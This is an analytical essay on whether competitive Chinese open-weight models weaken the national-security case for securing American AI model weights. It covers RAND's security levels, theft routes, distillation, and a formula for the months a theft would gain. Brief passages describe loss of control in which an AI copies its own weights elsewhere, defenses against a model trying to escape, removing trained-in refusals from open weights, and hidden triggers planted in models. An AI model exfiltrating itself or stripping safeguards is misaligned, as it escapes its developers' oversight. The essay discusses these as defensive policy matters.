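# Chinese open-weight AI models and the case for securing American model weights

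## What model weights are and why two camps want them secured

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their best models private. Many researchers, officials and security specialists want these companies to protect the weights against even the most capable foreign intelligence services. One common reason is rivalry with China, since anyone who copies the weights of the best American model has that model. But Chinese developers publish the weights of their strong models for anyone to download. If China can already build models nearly as good, it would seem to gain less from stealing American ones, and the case for security may have to rest on other reasons.

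### What a copy of the weights gives a thief

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the tokens into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next token across enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions slightly. Everything the finished model can do, from translating a letter to finding flaws in software, depends on the weights.

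Model weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Closed models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

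According to RAND, a thief with the weights file also needs enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. Architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers work with it and can remember it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights anyway. A thief with both the chips and the architecture can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to change how it behaves.

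Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the data centers needed to serve millions of users, the staff who built the model, the training data or the training code. The thief gets only one version of the model. To match the developer's next model, the thief has to steal again or assemble everything that training requires.

### Open-weight release, distillation and algorithmic insights

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download for free. Chinese examples include DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.AI's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Open-weight models trail the frontier (the most capable current models) by a matter of months on the hacking tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

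A developer cannot recall an open-weight release. It can delete the file from its own site, but it cannot delete other people's copies or monitor how they use them. Safeguards are fragile for the same reason. A company may train its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that such refusals often reside in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusal out and share the altered version. Other safeguards, such as filters on questions and bans on abusive accounts, run on the company's servers and do not come with the file.

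The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that theft of a closed model would create similar risks, potentially with none of the precautions a developer can take before a planned release. The report identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft offers little reassurance, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

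A rival can also gain capability from a model without copying its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique but accuse Chinese firms of using it on an industrial scale in violation of American providers' terms.

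Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models, held in code, documents and people's heads. Thiergart (2025) explained in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that these insights are harder to guard than weights because a valuable one may fit in a couple of lines of code.

### Attack routes and security levels

Most of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways someone might get at the weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others are bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before it reaches the company and, at the most extreme, military takeover. The list also includes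 distillation, because RAND counted imitating a model as well as copying it.

The researchers then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each route. The answers shaped the five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A defense generally belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for anyone less capable than leading state hackers, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have prepared for them.

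| Level | Attacks that a system at this level should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted attacks by professional hackers | Storing weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights harder to copy, two independent layers of security |
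| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data exploits the size of the weights, since frontier models take up terabytes. At a hypothetical one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte out of the building would take more than eleven days, during which someone might notice. The experts RAND consulted argued hotly over this measure, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They agreed broadly about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against every attacker,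 while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are best read as structured expert judgment, since nobody has tested them against real campaigns of that kind.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that Thiergart helps lead, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft of the requirements in March. The web edition, last updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families. They cover measures that take a long time to put in place, such as changes to buildings and hardware and the vetting of staff, because the task force does not think companies could retrofit a data center at short notice.

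Thiergart and colleagues want to defend against an operation equal to 1,000 people working for years, with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. They propose a network with no outside connections, containing "weight enclaves" where only approved code may run. The draft also covers research, software and model outputs, since a rival could use these to build something comparable. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research. A model stolen at that point could help build its successors, so the thief would have less need for the staff and know-how that don't come with the weights.

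### Where the companies stand

The frontier companies are well short of that. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 (summarized in Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That objection casts more doubt on the exact rating than on the conclusion that the companies fall short. Anthropic wrote in its own August 2026 risk report that its safeguards cannot handle state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

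Earlier estimates are consistent with this. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. By mid-2026 the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated them broadly equivalent to SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic. All of these are judgments made with partial information, but none rates any company as ready for an attack by a determined state. The essay warns particularly about internal models, which a developer has trained and uses but has not released. These may be more capable than anything on sale, and some have no safeguards because researchers removed them for testing.

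### Two reasons for the same locks

Under the national-lead rationale, model weights are a strategic asset that American developers must secure because theft would cost the United States a decisive lead over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this claim prominent in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. An essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, adds an economic argument for a federal effort against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Companies bear only part of the harm that a compromised model would do to the country, and any company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not.

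The safety rationale is that developers must secure weights to prevent misuse, loss of control or a rushed race, whichever country leads. A criminal group could misuse a stolen model by stripping its safeguards and using it to attack hospitals. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, perhaps because it has copied its weights to computers elsewhere. In a rushed race, developers cut back on testing because a rival is close behind. The SL5 Task Force says in a 2026 Foresight Institute speaker profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, that it wants to keep unsafe models from spreading to malicious states and groups, and to contain loss of control long enough for researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

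The same task force leads with national security in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page on the website of its host, the Institute for Security and Technology. It can make both appeals because the measures work the same way whatever the motive. A cap on outgoing data slows a foreign spy, a criminal or a misbehaving model, and Thiergart and colleagues observe that defenses against a model trying to escape overlap substantially with defenses against states. The contributors they thank include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency and the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. IFP's essay proposes that the government develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, which removes another source of disagreement because it commits nobody to slowing AI down today.

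Some people hold both views. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, wants America to keep its lead so that it can give up some of it for careful development, and argues that theft would leave no lead to give up. The two camps could still disagree about security measures. Isolating systems and restricting staff access could slow research, which is a serious drawback for someone who cares most about staying ahead but may be welcome to someone who fears a race. Priorities also differ, and in the draft standard the building requirements depend on whether a company is guarding only against theft of weights and encryption keys or also against sabotage, stolen insights and its own AI.

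Chinese progress makes the difference between the two rationales more important. The first depends on an American lead that theft could destroy, while the second, at least as its supporters state it, does not. If China can build nearly the same model itself, which reasons for securing the American one remain?

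## The claim that stolen weights would cost the United States its lead

The best-known argument that stolen weights would cost the United States its lead comes from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant models able to do the work of an AI researcher, could arrive by 2027. He expected an "intelligence explosion" in which these models would take over AI research and speed it up so much that superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, would soon follow. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs", he argued that American companies were on course to hand the results to the Chinese Communist Party because they protected their secrets about as well as an ordinary startup.

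### Why stealing GPT-4 would matter little

Aschenbrenner thought stolen weights would have done China little good in 2024. Someone who stole GPT-4 would have had a useful product but not the methods for making a better one.

Aschenbrenner was worried about the theft of a later model, one that could do AI researchers' work. An American company could run many copies of it to find better ways to train models, and the next model would be better still at finding them. If China stole the weights just as this began, it could run copies too. It wouldn't need the people who built the model, because the model could work out the next improvements itself. China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind, and in Aschenbrenner's words "any lead the US had would vanish."

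Like the SL5 Task Force, Aschenbrenner thought that defenses against a state would take years to build, so companies had to start while their weights were still hardly worth stealing. If a company waited, then just before superintelligence it would have to either press ahead and let China take the result, or stop until its security caught up and risk losing the lead.

Aschenbrenner considered protecting algorithmic insights even more urgent than protecting weights, since the companies were already making the discoveries that AGI would depend on. He estimated that stealing those insights would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold. As a historical example, he cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1940 reluctantly agreed not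 to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. German physicists had measured this incorrectly and, with no other results to check against, pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project. The example supports keeping research findings secret more directly than it supports securing a finished model's weights.

### The five premises

Aschenbrenner did not number his premises, but the case for securing weights on these grounds needs five:

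1. The United States has a substantial lead over China in AI.
2. The lead is decisive, or soon will be, because it brings military and economic dominance.
3. The weights carry the lead, so whoever copies them catches up.
4. China could put stolen weights to use at once.
5. Better security can prevent the theft.

The argument assumes a substantial American lead, which a competitive Chinese model directly challenges. If a Chinese lab can train a model nearly as good as the best American one, China gains less by stealing the American model. But this evidence is about today's models, and Aschenbrenner had already granted that stealing the models of his day would be no disaster. His argument requires an American lead at the point when AI takes over AI research. A small gap now makes that lead less likely but doesn't rule it out.

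Aschenbrenner argues in a companion chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and argues that superintelligence could compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He thinks the leading country could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, using better sensors to locate submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

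The quality of current Chinese models does not affect this argument. The comparison is weak because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would still have to design, test and manufacture most of its own. Aschenbrenner accepts that this could cause delays but doubts that they would save a country that was several years behind. He also thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough. If he is right, losing even a small American lead could be a catastrophe.

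By Aschenbrenner's account, stolen weights would cost the United States its lead only once a model can do AI research. Until then, much of the lead lies in algorithmic insights. RAND has since treated these as a separate target, with their own five security levels and 44 routes of attack. Competitive Chinese models also weaken the claim for now. No one has publicly confirmed a theft of American weights, so these models suggest that a country can get close to the frontier by other means.

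Chinese progress strengthens Aschenbrenner's case that China could use stolen weights immediately. Some critics had told him that China could not exploit stolen American secrets because it lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers acquire on the job. He replied that Chinese engineers already knew how to manage large training runs and that an insider could explain the missing methods in an hour-long call. Chinese labs have since trained much stronger models. Because they can build near-frontier models, they can presumably run stolen ones, so the critics' objection now looks weak.

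Chips are a more serious obstacle, because China would need a great many of them to run large numbers of automated researchers. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. Dozens of developers and universities share that computing power. Mahmood warns that Beijing could pool these chips in a single national project, and a stolen model that automates research would be a strong reason to do so.

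China might also hesitate to rely on an American model. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn's April 2026 testimony to a congressional commission, described China's incentives to steal as mixed. China blocks American AI services, and at the time it had not bought any of the advanced American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. Its officials may fear that a foreign model contains hidden triggers. In Lohn's view, Chinese companies are mainly competing to spread cheap models that are good enough, while American companies compete to build the best model at any cost. But he thinks the motive to steal is growing as the best models become useful for hacking and companies withhold some of them from sale. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet take AGI seriously, but he expected that to change.

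The case for securing American weights assumes that the security would work. Chinese models don't affect that assumption, but there are other reasons to doubt it. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project would reduce the chance of theft to single digits. No frontier company is ready for such an attack now, and IFP estimates that building data centers that could withstand one would cost tens of billions of dollars.

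Tighter security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argued that America would do better to work at 90 percent of full speed and keep the results than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. That is persuasive if security is what keeps China behind. But if Chinese labs would stay close even without stealing, a 10 percent slowdown would use up part of a small lead, and the security would protect less than he assumed.

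### His forecast about open models

Aschenbrenner expected the American lead to grow. He argued that open models were good in 2024 because companies had published nearly everything they learned until a couple of years earlier. The leading labs had since stopped publishing, so he predicted much wider gaps between labs, between countries, and between open models and the private frontier. He expected a few American labs to be "way ahead", with better methods equivalent to as much as 10 or 100 times more computing power.

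Open models did not decline in that way. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) reported that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models partly for their near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model matched them on performance and price. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), a March review for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing fiercer competition between the two countries but says he missed both China's independent innovation and the success of open models.

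*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), another review written partly with AI, grades eight forecasts and marks only this one "wrong". It argues that if anyone can download a near-frontier model within months, locking down the labs can delay China from getting the capability but not prevent it. One reader objected that open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on private ones. The author conceded that "open models will fade" and "private models have a lasting advantage" are separate claims, and that only the first had clearly failed. The distinction is fair, but the case for treating weights as state secrets depends more on the second claim.

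Aschenbrenner's prediction that American labs would be far ahead also depended on their algorithmic secrets not leaking. He expected key breakthroughs to leak within one to two years, and he named such leaks as the most likely way for China to stay competitive. A defender could therefore say that China kept up because the labs ignored his advice.

This has some support, since the House committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. But Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that policy should not assume their advances rest solely on theft. Distillation is also a different problem from the one Aschenbrenner described, because a company could vet every employee and seal every data center without stopping it. His forecast holds under the exception only to the extent that Chinese labs obtained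 secrets that better security would have protected.

### If China had equal models

Some people told Aschenbrenner that leaks would not matter much because American companies would stay ahead by moving faster. He replied that China might win with equal models, because it could build more computing power and might take fewer precautions. He expected the largest clusters in the race to superintelligence to need 100 gigawatts of electricity, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States had in total. He judged Chinese chips to be two or three times worse value than Nvidia's, but thought China could afford them.

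This reply supports a broader conclusion than he needed. If China can win once its models equal America's, it can also win with equal models it built itself, so securing American weights would block only one route. A competitive Chinese model would then be alarming even if no weights had been stolen, and the response would have to include more than weight security.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about computing power has not held up well so far either. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cites an analysis projecting that China's Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in portraying China as short of chips, but it also acknowledges that China has cheap and abundant energy. Aschenbrenner had expected electricity to be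 the main constraint, but for China it appears to be chips.

A shortage of chips makes it harder for China to pull ahead even with models as good as America's, but it also makes stolen weights more attractive, because a thief doesn't have to train the model. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* similarly argues that America's advantage in computing makes its unreleased weights valuable to rivals that lag behind.

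Besides beating China, Aschenbrenner gives the main safety reasons for securing weights in the same chapter: misuse by terrorists and rogue states, AI systems that escape control, and a race too close to leave time for making superintelligence safe. A reader who rejects his argument about the national lead can still find most of the safety argument there.

### How officials and think tanks make the case now

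Members of Congress have made a more cautious version of the argument. In June 2025 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, according to the office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2025), one of the sponsors. The bill would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft. Senator Todd Young, who sponsored the Senate version with Mark Kelly, said in a statement carried by FedScoop that "America’s leadership in advanced technology depends on our ability to protect it." This argument assumes only that the United States leads and that theft would erode its lead, so it does not depend on any view about superintelligence.

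*America's Endangered AI*, a March 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, warns that weak defenses could cede to Beijing a competitive advantage that cost trillions of dollars. It calls for binding minimum controls on how companies store weights and who has access to them. IAPS, a think tank, sees the theft of internal models as the main danger.

Mahmood responds most directly to the objection that Chinese progress undermines the case for securing American weights. He concedes that America's lead is "slight" but says it would be larger if China had not stolen so much, since Chinese developers cannot build the best models unaided. On this view, a strong Chinese model is a sign that security has already failed. He wants Congress to have the Pentagon impose minimum security standards on all AI developers, including those with no military contracts.

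Mahmood's evidence only partly supports this claim, because most of it concerns distillation rather than stolen weights. His firmest case of theft from inside the companies is that of Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of Google's trade secrets about AI. Mahmood also reports that some insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, but their belief is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

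Anthropic, which has its own weights to protect, describes the lead as something America still has to secure. It says American models are at least several months ahead and thinks the right policies could extend this to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It proposes tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports, but does not list protecting weights from theft.

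## The argument that strong Chinese models make theft matter less

Seven months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which had Americans asking whether they still had a lead for anyone to steal. Together with Alibaba's Qwen models, R1 made it plausible to argue that China gains little by stealing what it can nearly build itself.

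### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, o1, the previous September, but outsiders knew little about how such models worked until DeepSeek published its method.

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens. The team gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, and had it write 16 answers to each. A program scored every answer for correctness and format, and the team compared each score with the others in its group:

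advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8 percent.

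DeepSeek put R1's weights online under a license that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. It also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs.

Alibaba has released Qwen models since 2023. Its Qwen3 series, released in April 2025, has eight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained them on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. Earlier Qwen models supplied some of that text by extracting it from PDF files or writing new textbooks and code. Alibaba had restricted some earlier Qwen models to research, but it allowed commercial use of all of Qwen3. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It also counts more than a dozen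 Chinese organizations that release powerful open models, so the supply does not depend on one startup.

R1 caused the greater shock. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, and the White House called the model a "wake-up call" for American AI companies, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*. According to Lawfare, commentators asked whether export controls on chips had failed and even whether America's lead had disappeared.

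Some of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3, the language model behind R1, and it charged about 4 percent of o1's price for R1. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* points out that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not staff, hardware or earlier experiments. At the usual rate of progress, the final run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by then anyway. According to the article, the real change was that anyone could download the models.

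A spy who stole o1 on the day OpenAI introduced it would have had it for about four months before a rough equivalent appeared online for free.

### The value of a theft in months

Stealing an American model helps the thief only until it could have built or downloaded one as good. If Chinese labs are about to match the model, stealing it gives China that capability only slightly sooner. A country or criminal group that cannot train such models benefits only until someone else publishes a comparable one.

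For China, a simple formula gives the value of a theft in time:

**Months gained = public gap + (American unreleased lead − Chinese unreleased lead) − time to put the stolen model to use**

If the result is below zero, the thief gains nothing. The public gap is the time between an American release and a Chinese release that matches it. A country's unreleased lead is how far its best internal model is ahead of its best released one. The last term covers finding chips, getting the model running and checking it for hidden triggers.

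Suppose an American company finishes an internal model in January and releases an equally good one in May. A Chinese lab has its equivalent running internally in November and releases it the following January, eight months after the American release. If China had copied the American weights as soon as they existed and needed a month to get them running, it would have had the model in February, nine months before the Chinese lab had its own.

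In that example the American unreleased lead is four months and the Chinese one is two, a difference of two months. The table varies only the public gap. It keeps this difference at two months and the time to use the model at one month for illustration, because outsiders do not know the real figures.

| Public gap | Months gained by theft | Growth in the length of tasks AI can do over that time |
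|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 19 | about 39 times |
| 8 months | 9 | about 5.7 times |
| 3 months | 4 | about 2.2 times |

The last column uses a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If China's own models could manage one-hour tasks, a stolen model 19 months ahead (a little over five doublings) could manage tasks of about 39 hours, and one four months ahead (just over one doubling) could manage tasks of just over two hours.

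The benefit of theft therefore shrinks sharply but does not disappear. Even if Chinese labs matched every American release on the same day, a thief would still gain one month under these assumptions, because American internal models would be ahead of Chinese internal models.

The growth figures may be too high for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. That alone would not change the table, which shows growth, not absolute length. But Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the real doubling time were twice as long, at 7.2 months, the three growth factors would be about 6.2, 2.4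 and 1.5.

The table also overstates how much the gain from theft shrinks, because it allows one month to start using a stolen model, however far behind the thief is. A country 18 months behind would probably need longer. If it needed six months, the theft would gain it 14 months and a factor of about 15, instead of 19 months and a factor of 39.

The unreleased leads can change too. If American companies held back their best models for longer and the difference between the two leads grew from two months to eight, a theft would gain ten months even with a public gap of only three. A small public gap is therefore weak evidence about the value of internal models, the ones IAPS most wants to protect.

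A smaller prize matters for policy because security has a cost. Aschenbrenner was willing to slow American research by 10 percent to keep the results safe. Over a year, that costs 1.2 months of progress. If the alternative is the risk of one theft during the year, the slowdown pays for itself only when it lowers that risk by enough:

- by more than about 6 percentage points if a theft would gain China 19 months
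- by more than about 13 points if it would gain 9 months
- by 30 points if it would gain 4 months.

This calculation assumes that a month lost by the United States is exactly as bad as a month gained by China. It also assumes that every month is equally valuable, which defenders of strong security dispute. It leaves out the safety reasons for securing weights.

### Cheaper routes than theft

A government deciding whether to steal a model also has to consider the expense and risks of the attempt, and its alternatives. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, compares the cost of training a model with that of Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment and reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a discovered theft could cause a diplomatic crisis and lead the companies to tighten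 security, so an attacker might get only one chance. If the thief published the model or sold access to it, the developer could prove where it came from, for example if it had trained the model to respond to a secret passphrase.

The alternatives to theft carry much less risk. A Chinese lab can download open models, read published methods such as DeepSeek's, do its own research and distill American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that distillation bypasses the weight protections that American companies have paid for. Distillation also produces training data on American computers, which saves scarce Chinese chips for other work. Other Chinese developers can then distill the first lab's model. According to LawAI, a legal research group, distillation is not model theft, because it involves no break-in and the distiller never sees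 inside the original model.

The substitution argument is that a state with these options has less reason to attempt a risky theft. The argument does not depend on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain the performance of Kimi K3. If he is right, Chinese labs are better at building models themselves, which also reduces what they would gain from theft.

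But distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so the argument is weakest for internal models, which would be the most valuable to steal. Brundage adds that distillation may not be enough where the base model (the model before its final rounds of training) matters. He says that even if R1 did learn partly from o1, it still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests.

The same argument implies that stolen weights would become more valuable if Chinese labs fell further behind. That could happen if American companies and the government detected and deterred distillation, as CNAS wants them to. Anyone who thinks distillation explains most of China's progress should therefore expect a successful crackdown to make weight security more important.

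### Leadership through adoption

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues more broadly against relying on restrictions. It accepts that export controls can buy time, but says they can no longer determine who leads in AI now that open models spread everywhere and developers around the world improve them. On this view, the leader is the country whose models everyone else builds on. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and developers had made more than 200,000 variants of Qwen. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

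The essay is about export controls and a proposal to restrict American open-weight releases, so applying its argument to theft extends it. Securing weights does not persuade a university in Brazil or a startup in Kenya to build on an American model. Stealing them would also do little to win such users for China, which could hardly publish a stolen model without revealing the theft. If adoption decides which country leads, weight security has little effect on the outcome.

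This diffusion argument is persuasive about commercial influence but much less so about military power. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model to find flaws in foreign software does not need anyone else to adopt it. The essay concedes that controls still help protect sensitive military technology, and that downloads do not automatically bring revenue.

Even as methods spread, two countries that know the same techniques may build very different models. Just Security's earlier article on DeepSeek argued that more efficient training makes computing power more important, because American companies can apply the same improvements to much larger collections of chips.

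### Writers who come close to the conclusion

Writers have made only parts of the argument against relying on the national-lead rationale. None of those who come closest to making it in full concludes that companies should give up on protecting weights.

Banerjee comes nearest to making this argument. He writes that if open models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin," but he is discussing how much another state might pay for a stolen copy. Like Aschenbrenner, he makes an exception for an internal model that greatly speeds up AI research.

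In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt grants that a more competitive Chinese industry makes security look "somewhat less appealing." But DeepSeek's R1 did not change his forecast much, because he already expected the two countries to end up roughly equal if AI advanced quickly. He thought American security would be too weak to stop China from stealing the key models, which would leave computing power as the most important difference. He also expected stronger Chinese labs to put stolen models to use sooner. He still wants high security in place before anyone builds superintelligence.

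Brundage rejects this argument. He imagines someone asking why weights matter if DeepSeek could replicate o1 for a few million dollars, or why anyone should guard a model that others can distill. He replies that American companies will keep building more expensive and more capable models, and that some weights will always be worth protecting. Even if a particular model is not worth the trouble, he thinks developers should have the security technology ready for one that is. This is a good reason to develop the technology, but it doesn't establish how many models need it.

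The *Two-Year Scorecard* also comes close to this argument when it concludes that lockdown only delays China. A delay may still be worth having, and the formula estimates how long it would be.

### What happens to the five premises

Strong Chinese models mainly weaken the premise that the United States has a substantial lead. If "substantial" means years, a gap of a few months between released models refutes the premise for those models. The premise could still hold for internal models, since outsiders cannot see how far ahead they are.

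Strong Chinese models weaken the premise that the American lead is decisive or soon will be. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could be decisive. A theft that gained China 19 months would fall within that range, but one that gained it four months would be too small unless a fast intelligence explosion made even a few months decisive.

R1 also weakens the premise that the lead lies in the weights, though less than it might seem. It suggests there are other ways to catch up, but the premise requires only that copying the weights is one way. A better objection is that a thief who steals one version of a model soon falls behind again, unless that version is good enough to speed up the thief's own research.

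The argument does not weaken the premise that China could use stolen weights immediately. If anything, stronger Chinese labs would need less time to start using them, and a shorter delay makes theft more valuable in the formula.

The remaining premise is that better security can prevent theft, and Chinese progress affects it only indirectly. A state with good alternatives may not make theft a top priority, and an ordinary operation is easier to stop than one with unlimited backing.

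## The argument that a narrow lead still needs protecting

DeepSeek convinced some people that American companies needed more security. In spring 2025, Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS in The Cipher Brief, argued that DeepSeek's success had exposed how fragile the American lead was, with experts putting China only 7 to 10 months behind. They thought investment and chip controls could preserve or even widen the lead, but only if China could not steal the results.

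### Internal models as the main prize

Covino and Delaney worried less about products such as ChatGPT than about internal models. These include future releases still in testing and specialized models that a company uses for its own AI research and may never sell. They argued that internal models will become attractive targets as China closes the gap.

The months-gained formula supports part of this argument. Suppose again that American companies finish a model four months before releasing it, Chinese companies finish theirs two months before, and a thief needs one month to get a stolen model running. A thief who waits until release day loses four months.

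| Public gap | Months gained by stealing the model on release day | Months gained by stealing it as soon as it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15 | 19 |
| 8 months | 5 | 9 |
| 3 months | 0 | 4 |

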